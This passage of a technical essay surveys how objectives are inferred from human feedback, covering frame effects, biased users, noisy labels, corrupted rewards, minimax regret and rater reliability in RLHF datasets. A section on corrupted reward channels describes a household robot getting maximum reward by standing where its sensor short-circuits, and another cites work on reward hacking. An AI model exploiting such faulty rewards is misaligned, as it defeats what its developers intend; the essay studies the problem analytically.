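Their third assumption is harder to defend in general. Someone may stay out of the plan under both defaults because they are short-sighted, and the method would count this as a preference. Changing a frame can only expose mistakes that depend on that frame. For example, swapping the order of two answers would reveal which raters simply pick the first one, but it would miss a length bias, as would the self-consistency check on annotators.

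### When the frame makes an option more attractive

Shops frame products with labels such as "bestseller", which may make them more attractive to customers. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) assume that an option $x$ has utility $u(x)$ without the label and $u(x)+v(x)$ with it, where $v(x)$ is never negative, and that people choose the option with the highest total utility. The model implies that removing the label from an option someone didn't choose never changes their choice.

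Even aggregate choice data can contradict this model. In an example of Cheung and Masatlioglu, 70% of people choose product $a$ when nothing has a label, 45% when only $b$ or only $c$ has one, and 10% when both do. Under the model, anyone who gives up $a$ when both products have labels must find at least one labelled product better than $a$, and would also have given up $a$ if only that product had a label. Each label alone draws away 25% of people, so the two together can draw away at most 50%, and at least 20% should still choose $a$ rather than the 10% in the example.

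In a more specific version of the model, each option has one weight with the label and another without it, and people choose options in proportion to these weights. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. If $a$ has a weight of 2 and the label raises the weight of $b$ from 1 to 3, the share choosing $b$ rises from 33% to 60%. The label adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to the reward of $b$. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that choices with at most two labels at a time are enough to determine all the weights, up to a common factor.

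A developer could then remove the label's effect from the learned reward, but as with length, the weights don't show whether to remove it.

### Users who misread their own experience

Sometimes the distortion affects what people learn from their experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several tools, each with an unknown probability of working, which is a multi-armed bandit problem. The user updates their beliefs correctly, given what they think happened. Before each choice, they draw a random guess at each tool's success rate from their current beliefs and use the tool with the highest guess, a method called Thompson sampling. The observer sees which tool the user picks, but not whether it works.

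In the first model, the user's misperception is static. They recognise a success with probability $u$ and mistake a failure for a success with probability $v$, whatever they believed beforehand. A tool that works with probability $\mu$ then seems to work with probability

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

With $u=0.75$ and $v=0.15$, tools that work 20%, 50% and 60% of the time seem to a biased user to work 27%, 45% and 51% of the time. By Theorem 4.3, this user makes every sequence of choices with the same probability as an unbiased user whose tools actually work 27%, 45% and 51% of the time. The two users start with the same beliefs, perceive successes equally often and choose by the same rule, so any differences between their beliefs or choices are due to chance. An observer who initially considers the two explanations equally probable will still do so after any number of choices.

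This matters most when the misperception reverses the ranking of the tools. With $u=0.3$ and $v=0.8$, a tool that works 90% of the time seems to the user to work 35% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. An observer who assumes the user is unbiased will recommend the worse tool.

In simulations with up to 800 choices, even the best possible classifier identified the kind of user correctly only half the time. An observer who could also see whether the tools worked learned which kind of user was choosing. So developers who can test the tools themselves may not face this problem. But many results, such as whether advice helped someone, are as hard for developers to see as the user's perception of them.

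### Forced failures

The second model is of confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The user always recognises a success, but the probability of recognising a failure is at most

$$C(1-m)^p$$

where $m$ is the success rate the user expects, $C$ is positive and $p$ is greater than 1. The more confident the user is in a tool, the more likely they are to explain away its failures. Such a user can become stuck with an inferior tool forever. In one simulation, users began with a high opinion of a tool that worked half the time, and 1,824 of 4,000 remained stuck with it, although another tool worked 80% of the time.

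An observer can expose this bias by making the user's favourite tool fail repeatedly. Suppose the user starts out as if they had seen the tool succeed 5 times and fail once, so they expect it to work 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user counts 5 successes and 17 failures, and expects the tool to work 23% of the time. A user who mistakes every failure for a success counts 21 successes and 1 failure, and expects it to work 95% of the time. Whether the user picks the tool again then shows which kind of user they probably are.

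Theorem 5.2 states that, for any error rate $\delta$, if the user starts out confident enough in the tool, there is a finite number of forced failures after which the bias can be identified from the user's next choice with an error rate of at most $\delta$. "Confident enough" means that the user's chance of ever recognising one of the failures is provably at most $\delta/6$. The theorem assumes that both kinds of user start with the same beliefs.

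In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly, far fewer than the 260 required for the theorem's guarantee. In a gentler version, users chose freely and the observer made the tool fail whenever they picked it. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users soon stopped picking the tool, so they experienced fewer than 10 forced failures on average.

However, the simulated bias was extreme. With the settings used, a user who expects the tool to work 83% of the time recognises only about 3 in 10,000 of its failures. The test still worked for users who initially recognised 8% of failures. For users who initially recognised 11%, the gentler version didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds, but forcing them to keep using the tool reached it in about 24 rounds.

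Forced failures don't always help with static misperception. If biased users never mistake a failure for a success ($v=0$), they see every forced failure as a failure, just as unbiased users do, so the two groups still behave identically however the observer uses forced failures. If $v$ is positive, biased users will mistake some forced failures for successes, which gives the observer some information, but nobody has shown how much.

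| | Static misperception | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Cannot reveal the bias | Unknown |
| Forcing failures | No help if $v=0$, no guarantee otherwise | Reveals the bias if the user is confident enough |

The case for intervening is incomplete because its two theorems concern different biases. One shows that watching is useless under static misperception, and the other shows that intervention works under confirmation bias. No one has proved that an observer can't detect confirmation bias just by watching.

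The researchers also used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. Given only the user's choices, it did no better than chance. When it was also given a record of forced failures, its yes-or-no answers were at most 68% accurate, but its confidence scores did considerably better at ranking biased users above unbiased ones.

### What such a test would cost

*From Observation to Intervention* acknowledges that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in a real product, because users would become frustrated or leave. It also argues that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need users' consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can check.

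Consent creates a difficulty because a user who knows that some failures are staged has a good reason to ignore them. An unbiased user might then keep using the tool, and the test would classify them as biased. A biased user may also abandon the tool out of annoyance without changing their mind about it. The researchers suggest randomised controls to separate changes in belief from fatigue, annoyance and distrust, but they have not yet tested any of this on people.

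## What can be decided when the feedback leaves several objectives open?

Developers usually have to act before anyone can run the experiment that would show what users want, but they don't always need its result. When varying the default showed that between 50% and 80% of users prefer short answers, the developers could make short answers the default without knowing the exact share. In general, an action is safe if no other action scores higher under any objective in the identified set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though comparisons only partially identify the reward.

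### How many bad labels a majority can survive

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A, but some raters clicked without reading. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, work out what we can still learn from such data if we know that at most a share $\lambda$ of the labels are worthless. They assume nothing about the worthless labels, which might all favour A or all favour B.

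Let $q$ be the observed share of labels for A, $p$ the true share, and $r$ the share for A among the worthless labels. If worthless labels are equally common among people who prefer A and people who prefer B, then $q=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda r$. Setting $r$ to 1 and then to 0 gives

$$\frac{q-\lambda}{1-\lambda}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\lambda}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Without the assumption that errors are unrelated to the true preference, the range widens to $q\pm\lambda$, because all the errors might come from people who prefer B and clicked A. For $q=0.60$:

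| Highest possible share of worthless labels | True share for A, errors unrelated to preference | True share for A, any errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% to 63% | 55% to 65% |
| 15% | 53% to 71% | 45% to 75% |
| 25% | 47% to 80% | 35% to 85% |

We can conclude from the labels that most people prefer A if the ceiling on the error rate is below 20% and errors are unrelated to preference. If errors can be arbitrary, the ceiling must be below 10%. A ceiling of 15% therefore settles the question only if errors are unrelated to preference, and a ceiling of 25% doesn't settle it under either assumption.

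The same reasoning applies to scores. If at most 10% of scores are worthless and errors are unrelated to the truth, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the recorded scores. The true mean lies between the average of the recorded scores without the top tenth and their average without the bottom tenth.

The labels alone can't establish the ceiling $\lambda$, because they are always consistent with there being no errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on several preference datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. With a ceiling of 39%, even unrelated errors could overturn any majority below about 69%. The flagged share isn't a true ceiling, because Cleanlab may flag sincere but unusual labels and miss a common bias.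 If every rater gives a bonus for length, every label is potentially distorted, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bounds are uninformative.

### When any reward might be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what a system can learn when the reward it observes in some states differs from the true one. In one example, water from the shower causes a short circuit in a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there.

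Their first theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any true reward function can occur with any corruption. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have.

Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the sensor is right, or it reverses every reward and the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The readings are the same in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way. Over 10 steps, its true rewards in the two cases add up to 10 whatever it does, so it gets at most 5 in at least one of them. A robot that knew the truth would get 10 in either case. Reversing both the true rewards and the sensor leaves the readings unchanged, just as reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behavior unchanged in Armstrong and Mindermann's planner–reward pairs.

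A robot that knows that only a few states are corrupt, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward, can still do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where this happens with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones. With 10 states that might be corrupt, the robot's regret approaches 0.9 per step. The robot sees each state's reward only from inside that state, so nothing can contradict a false reading. It settles on whichever reading is most likely under its prior, which may be false.

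### Checking one place from another

The robot could do better if it could learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen, perhaps by asking someone there. Suppose each of two rooms provides reward readings for both rooms, and at most one room is corrupt. The robot visits both rooms, and in each it reads 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. These readings must be right, because if either were wrong, both rooms would be corrupt. If each room gave a reading only for itself, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

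Everitt and colleagues show that if at most $k$ states are corrupt, the robot can learn the whole reward function when it can check each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2k$ states. With $k=2$, five states are enough because at least three give the correct reading, so the robot can take a majority vote. The robot must also be able to reach every state, and correct readings must agree exactly.

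This works because the errors depend on where the robot is, not on what it is judging. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible for faulty sensors, but that irrational behaviour and human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. For example, a majority vote can't correct a length bias that most raters share.

When cross-checks are impossible, the robot can choose at random among the many states with high readings instead of choosing the one with the highest. Everitt and colleagues prove that if good states are common and the robot can remain in any state, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step when one state in a thousand is corrupt. If one in ten is corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53.

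### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can keep every reward function that the evidence allows, known as the feasible reward set, instead of picking the one that fits best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators. The learner is given a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and it discards any reward function under which the shortfall would be larger.

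For example, suppose one commuter always takes route A, which is within 0.2 of the best route, and another always takes route B, which is within 0.1. Then no route can be more than 0.2 better than A or 0.1 better than B. Each new commuter either shrinks the set of possible objectives or leaves it unchanged.

No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, as long as together they cover enough of the problem. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues placed 20 portals in a 20-by-20 grid, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured the gap, under the learned reward, between the best policy and one that used all the portals correctly, so 0 would be perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.04. With a standard maximum-entropy method, the gap fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method tends to assign high rewards to frequent actions,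 and most demonstrators ignored most portals.

In another experiment, a small language model's reward was trained on five simulated demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned reward favoured a correct response over one with at most one mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%.

The weakness is that someone must supply the limits. If the second commuter is 0.5 short of the best and the learner assumes a limit of 0.1, it may discard the true objective, and further demonstrations can't restore it. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, but this requires some other way to tell good performance from bad. Even correct limits never rule out a constant reward, so the researchers choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline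 policy they assume to be much worse.

### Choosing when the objectives disagree

Suppose longer answers win comparisons, and two explanations remain. Either length helps readers, or it only impresses them. An assistant can write a long, medium or short answer, or its developers can first pay for a study that reveals which explanation is right:

| Choice | Value if length helps | Value if length only impresses | Largest regret | Average value if the first explanation has a 70% probability |
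|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Short | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Study costing 1, then the best answer | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |

Without the study, a developer who follows minimax regret (making the largest possible regret as small as possible) chooses the medium answer, while one who averages over the 70% prior chooses the long answer. Both would pay 1 for the study. If it cost 3, the first developer would still pay, because the study would reduce the largest possible regret from 4 to 3. The second would not, because paying would lower the average from 7 to 6.4.

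### Guarding against the worst objective

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, give a simple form of minimax regret for two options that compares the most one could lose by choosing each. This can give a clear answer even when the data don't settle which option is better. In the example with a ceiling of 25%, between 47% and 80% of people prefer A. If success means giving as many people as possible the answer they prefer, A is the better bet, because choosing A loses at most 7 percentage points compared with B, while choosing B could lose 60.

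A developer who can randomise would give B to a few users. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the minimax-regret choice is to randomise whenever the bounds allow either option to be better. Here, giving A to 90% of users reduces the largest average loss from 7 points to 6.

With limited data, the bounds are also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues recommend averaging each option's largest regret across plausible values of the bounds. They show that treating the best estimates of the bounds as exact can lead to worse decisions.

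The choice also depends on which objectives count as possible. Suppose the table included a third explanation, on which padding does real harm and the long, medium and short answers are worth −20, −6 and 8. Their largest regrets would become 28, 14 and 10, so minimax regret would now select the short answer, however improbable the third explanation is. The problem is worse in inverse reinforcement learning, because feasible rewards can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that every policy can then have infinite worst-case regret. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 avoids this, but they point out that nobody knows what bias this particular limit introduces.

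### Averaging over the objectives

Averaging is easier to carry out, since one can plan for the average of the feasible rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli show. The difficulty is choosing the prior. In the table, the long answer is best if the first explanation has a probability above 56%, the short answer if it is below 33%, and the medium answer in between. More comparisons won't change the probability of either explanation, so the decision depends on the prior even with unlimited data, as Christensen and colleagues note for the general case.

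Giving every reward function equal weight isn't neutral, because it can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for rewards between −1 and 1 and construct a prior that treats policies equally. Under this prior, if a person always acts optimally and never randomises, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the action they take in each state they visit and 0 for every other action available there.

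This is the same reward as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation of the cake eater, which assumes the person never makes a mistake. It works well in the original environment if the person is optimal. In a new environment, it favours repeating the same actions even when they have different effects. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a grid where the arrow actions moved in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting policy still favoured the demonstrated actions.

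### Asking another question

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different actions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore tracks which policies could still be optimal given people's answers so far. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) instead guides its questions with minimax regret, looking for the feasible reward under which the current policy would lose most.

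Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, apply this approach to the allocation of donor hearts. Participants compared results for the whole transplant system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery, instead of choosing between two patients. The method assumes that each participant's objective is a weighted sum of such goals, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. With only two goals, the first answer could show whether the first goal has more or less than half the weight, and each later answer could halve the remaining range. Seven error-free answers would narrow it to less than one percentage point. In the study, participants needed an average of about 40 comparisons each.

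The researchers then optimised an allocation policy for the participants' combined weights. It achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both figures measure value by the elicited weights, so they can't show whether the weights are right.

The weighted sum is a strong assumption, but without it, finding the best compromise between just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the case where people may have any objective that never treats more of a good thing as worse.

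New questions also don't help if the answers are distorted in the same way. In the study in the table, asking people again which answer they prefer wouldn't be enough, because anyone who mistakes length for effort would make the same mistake.

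## Do human raters meet these assumptions?

Asking more questions helps only if people's answers depend on what they want in roughly the way the learner assumes. Most methods for recovering an objective assume that raters have stable preferences, choose by a known rule and understand the question in the same way. Methods that combine answers from several raters usually also assume that the raters' errors are unrelated. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on real people, mostly in small studies.

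### Scores that change when nothing else does

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. He called such answers non-attitudes, because the people seemed to have no opinion to report. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score.

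In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether people rate similar prompts consistently in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains their ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on 100-point scales. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

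These figures don't measure how often people change their minds. The PRISM pairs have matching prompts, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also have identical responses. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from pairs in which the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so different scores were appropriate. The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs are included. In a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, reported in an appendix, 55% were inconsistent. That share hardly changes when the prompts must be identical instead of loosely similar, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from something other than the prompt, possibly differences between the responses.

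The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave different scores to the same response by the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching at 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. But they had selected these cases because the scores differed, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also used the non-attitude label when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score, which largely explains why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges received it.

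Annotators whose scores are unstable may still make stable comparisons. The annotator who scored the greeting at 10 and 100 might still choose it over a rude reply every time. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering the abstract questions Converse studied.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but three pairs of its prompts make essentially the same request in different words. On these, 71% of the 281 pairs of scores were within 15 points, and 17% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

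This kind of variation can be useful to a learner. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model infers a reward gap of 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it is often reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. But the same 75% could come from someone who always chooses A under three wordings of the question and always chooses B under a fourth. The inferred gap would then depend on how often the developers use each wording, and would be 0 if they used the fourth half the time.

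### Strict raters and the top of the scale

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters are more lenient. For each rater and each type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculate the variance of the rater's scores across prompts of that type. They divide this by the variance they would expect from grouping the same rater's scores at random. They treat a low ratio as consistency, because it means the rater gives similar scores to prompts about the same type of harm.

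Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher than the others, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their mean score was −0.65. Removing the high-ratio raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

The limit at 100 could produce the same link between consistency and strictness. Suppose two raters make no errors and agree on the order of six prompts, but one gives every prompt 30 points more, up to the maximum:

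| Rater | Scores for three prompts about one type of harm | Scores for three other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 70, 90 | 0, 10, 20 | 0.31 |
| Strict | 80, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50 | 0.14 |

The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent only because the scale ends at 100. Without that limit, the two ratios would be equal. Dividing by each rater's own baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the limit compresses the scores for harmful prompts more than the baseline. The bottom of the scale would have the opposite effect, making lenient raters look consistent, so this explanation works only if scores cluster near 100 more than near 0. Repeating the analysis without prompts that score near either end would help test this explanation.

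The ratio also has a more basic weakness, which is that it compares scores for different prompts. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild cases of a harm from severe ones therefore gets a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some votes are so close that almost any change of raters would flip them. Dropping half the raters at random would show how many of the changes are due to consistency.

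### Is this just noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for raters and items, could account for all of this. They reply that different responses need different treatment. A response with no preference behind it contains no information, while one that depends on the wording still contains some information about the person if the wording stays fixed.

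The distinction matters even more for recovering an objective than this reply suggests, because random choices that are equally common for all comparisons only shrink the inferred reward gaps, while the influence of wording can reverse which answer wins.

Another objection is that the raters simply weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the item. Repeating items can't fully separate the two explanations. In the model that Liu and colleagues use for their self-consistency check, an annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of items, and even when attentive has a probability $\delta/2$ of answering differently the second time. The probability of giving the same answer twice is then

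$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta(1-\delta)$$

An annotator who pays attention 80% of the time and has fairly stable preferences ($\delta=0.1$) repeats 86% of their answers, and so does one who always pays attention but has less stable preferences ($\delta=0.28$). The repeat rate depends only on the product $\eta(1-\delta)$, so it can't distinguish these annotators, even though better pay or shorter shifts might help the first and probably wouldn't help the second.

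Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some errors are systematic, in response to the objection that errors average out and so the standard method works well enough in practice. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF data or how much they affect trained models. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

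### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from one rater to the next. Agreement among raters can't show that they do, as in the example of three raters who relied on the same misleading impression. To detect a shared error, researchers need known answers or some change that shouldn't affect the judgement. The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms provide such a change:

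| Subject of the two prompts | Raters whose scores differ by more than 30 | Difference between the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 5% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 1.1 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 14.9 |

About as many raters changed their scores sharply for the app as for the reactor. The changes for the app went in both directions and nearly cancelled, but those for the reactor mostly went the same way, so recruiting more raters wouldn't remove the reactor difference. That difference is an error only if the two prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher judged whether they were. The reactor prompt that raters found more harmful mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, so some raters may have seen a real difference in intent.

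Not every rater reacted to the wording, since 58% scored the two reactor prompts within 15 points of each other. This is mildly encouraging for methods that assume that no spurious factor affects all raters, although a difference of up to 15 points may still reflect some effect.

Other influences affect every rater, because all raters on a project usually see the same instructions and answer the same question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. If developers tell all raters that their answers will train a model, those answers may all shift in the same direction.

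Researchers can show that raters share a taste much more easily than they can show that the taste is a mistake. This is true of a taste for confident tone, neat formatting or agreement with the user, as it is for length. To show that liking these things is an error, researchers need cases where they know which answer is better, such as when the confident answer is false.

### Judging the decision or the outcome

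The usual model of how people rate recorded behaviour assumes that they add up the rewards within each stretch and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would probably say the second did better.

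Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. For a stretch of behaviour $\sigma$, they define

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of acting optimally from the current state, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking the observed action and acting optimally afterwards. The log-odds of preferring one stretch to another are then the second stretch's regret minus the first's.

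Regret-based preferences, in which raters judge decisions rather than outcomes, can reveal more about the objective. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe option is worth 0. A rater who judges outcomes and never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. That ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worse on average than the safe option. A rater who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it lost, and the safe option when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences identify the set of optimal policies whether or not raters make random errors, while preferences based on summed reward don't always do so.

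To find out which model fits people better, researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had assigned the true objective, they knew it and could test the rater model separately. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how people judge by their own values.

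| Rater model | Prediction loss | Typical probability given to the choice people made |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a probability by taking the exponential of its negative. The regret model predicts people's choices better than the other model, but neither predicts them well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could also say that they had no preference, and neither model can do better than a coin flip on those answers.

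With about 180 or more preferences, the rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. This comparison is biased toward the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without that part, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

For a chatbot that gives a single response, it makes little difference which model is right. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows either of them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point about most current uses of RLHF for language models. The choice of model matters when a rater judges part of a long task, such as the first hour of a software project. Having people compare whole runs instead of short segments,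 as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does, can limit the problem.

### Changing the raters instead of the model

If people don't follow the assumed model, developers can try to make them follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery task. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they showed people either the summed reward or the regret of each stretch. People's choices moved closer to the model based on the number they saw. Developers couldn't show these numbers in practice, because they would need to know the reward already.

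The researchers then trained two groups of 10 people, each to calculate one of the two quantities themselves. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than untrained people did. But the rewards learned from the choices of the group trained on summed reward were worse than those learned from the untrained group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the summed-reward model's identification problems. Raters can therefore match the assumed model better and still give the learner less useful information.

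The researchers changed only the question in another experiment, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. In a version of the task with random teleports, a question designed to focus people on expected results shifted them significantly towards the regret model, which the researchers hadn't intended.

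These methods assume that the training or wording changes how people express their objective but not the objective itself. Economists make a similar exclusion assumption about frames. The assumption is safe when the researchers assign the objective, but less safe when people judge by their own values, since a rater trained to focus on immediate outcomes may come to care less about later ones.

### What raters believe the system can do

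The regret model assumes that the system will act optimally after the stretch ends, but raters may expect it to do worse. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to prefer the longer one. The paper therefore replaces the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the rater imagines the system will follow.

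The researchers tested whether such beliefs matter by asking people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers about two times out of three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

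The analysis has some weaknesses. The researchers collected data from 259 people, kept 146 after quality checks, and then balanced the groups. They also analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The video could have affected which answers people felt confident about, so the groups may have ended up with different mixes of questions.

If the effect is real, a learner that does not account for it can treat people's doubts about the system as part of their values. It would infer that people who distrust the car dislike speed, and the learned reward would still favour slow driving after the car had improved.

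Raters with accurate beliefs don't always produce the best policy. Simulations on a grid with cliffs varied how often the system acted at random and how often the simulated raters assumed it did. When the system acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced a better policy than raters who assumed it was flawless, with an average return of −7.4 against −8.5. When it acted at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it was flawless produced the better policy, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

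### One word, several questions

A rater can be attentive, consistent and unbiased and still answer a different question from the one the developers had in mind. When raters are asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it.

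Suppose answer A is more informative than B by 2 units, and B is more supportive than A by 2 units. Half the raters take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A 88% of the time, while the other half take it to mean supportive and choose B 88% of the time. A's pooled win rate is then 50%, the same as if every rater were indifferent.

Showing the same pair again would reveal that they aren't, because each rater would repeat their choice 79% of the time. But the repeats wouldn't show whether the raters want different things or read the word differently. Developers could learn more by asking everyone which answer is more *informative*. If each rater then chooses A 88% of the time, they agree about the answers, and at least part of their disagreement may have been about the word.

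If people want different things, it may make sense for developers to give them different answers. If they only read the question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question, for example by asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity. Someone then has to decide how much each quality counts, a decision the vague question had left to the raters.

Statisticians test for such differences by analyzing differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who answer most questions alike, and look for a question that the groups still answer differently. This method can't detect a misreading that everyone shares. If all raters take "harmless" to mean "polite", the groups will answer alike, and the learner will recover a preference for politeness.

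### Where the assumptions hold best

Ghafouri and colleagues think the standard approach works reasonably well when people understand the criterion the same way, already have stable views, and can express those views through the question asked. Many comparisons where one answer is clearly better probably meet these conditions. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters gave nearly the same score to both versions of the harmless question about bank executives, compared with 58% for the reactor question.

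Raters are also easier to check when the options they compare differ clearly. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three datasets where most comparisons are close, an expert would have to review 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to distinguish careful from careless work reasonably well, even with the best possible test. The expert would need to review far fewer on a fourth dataset, where most comparisons have a clear winner.

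Checkable answers are better still, because developers can measure raters' errors with a validation sample. But human feedback is most needed where answers can't be checked, such as on political neutrality or emotional support. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences to be least common in these areas.

Developers can add several tests to ordinary rating work:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
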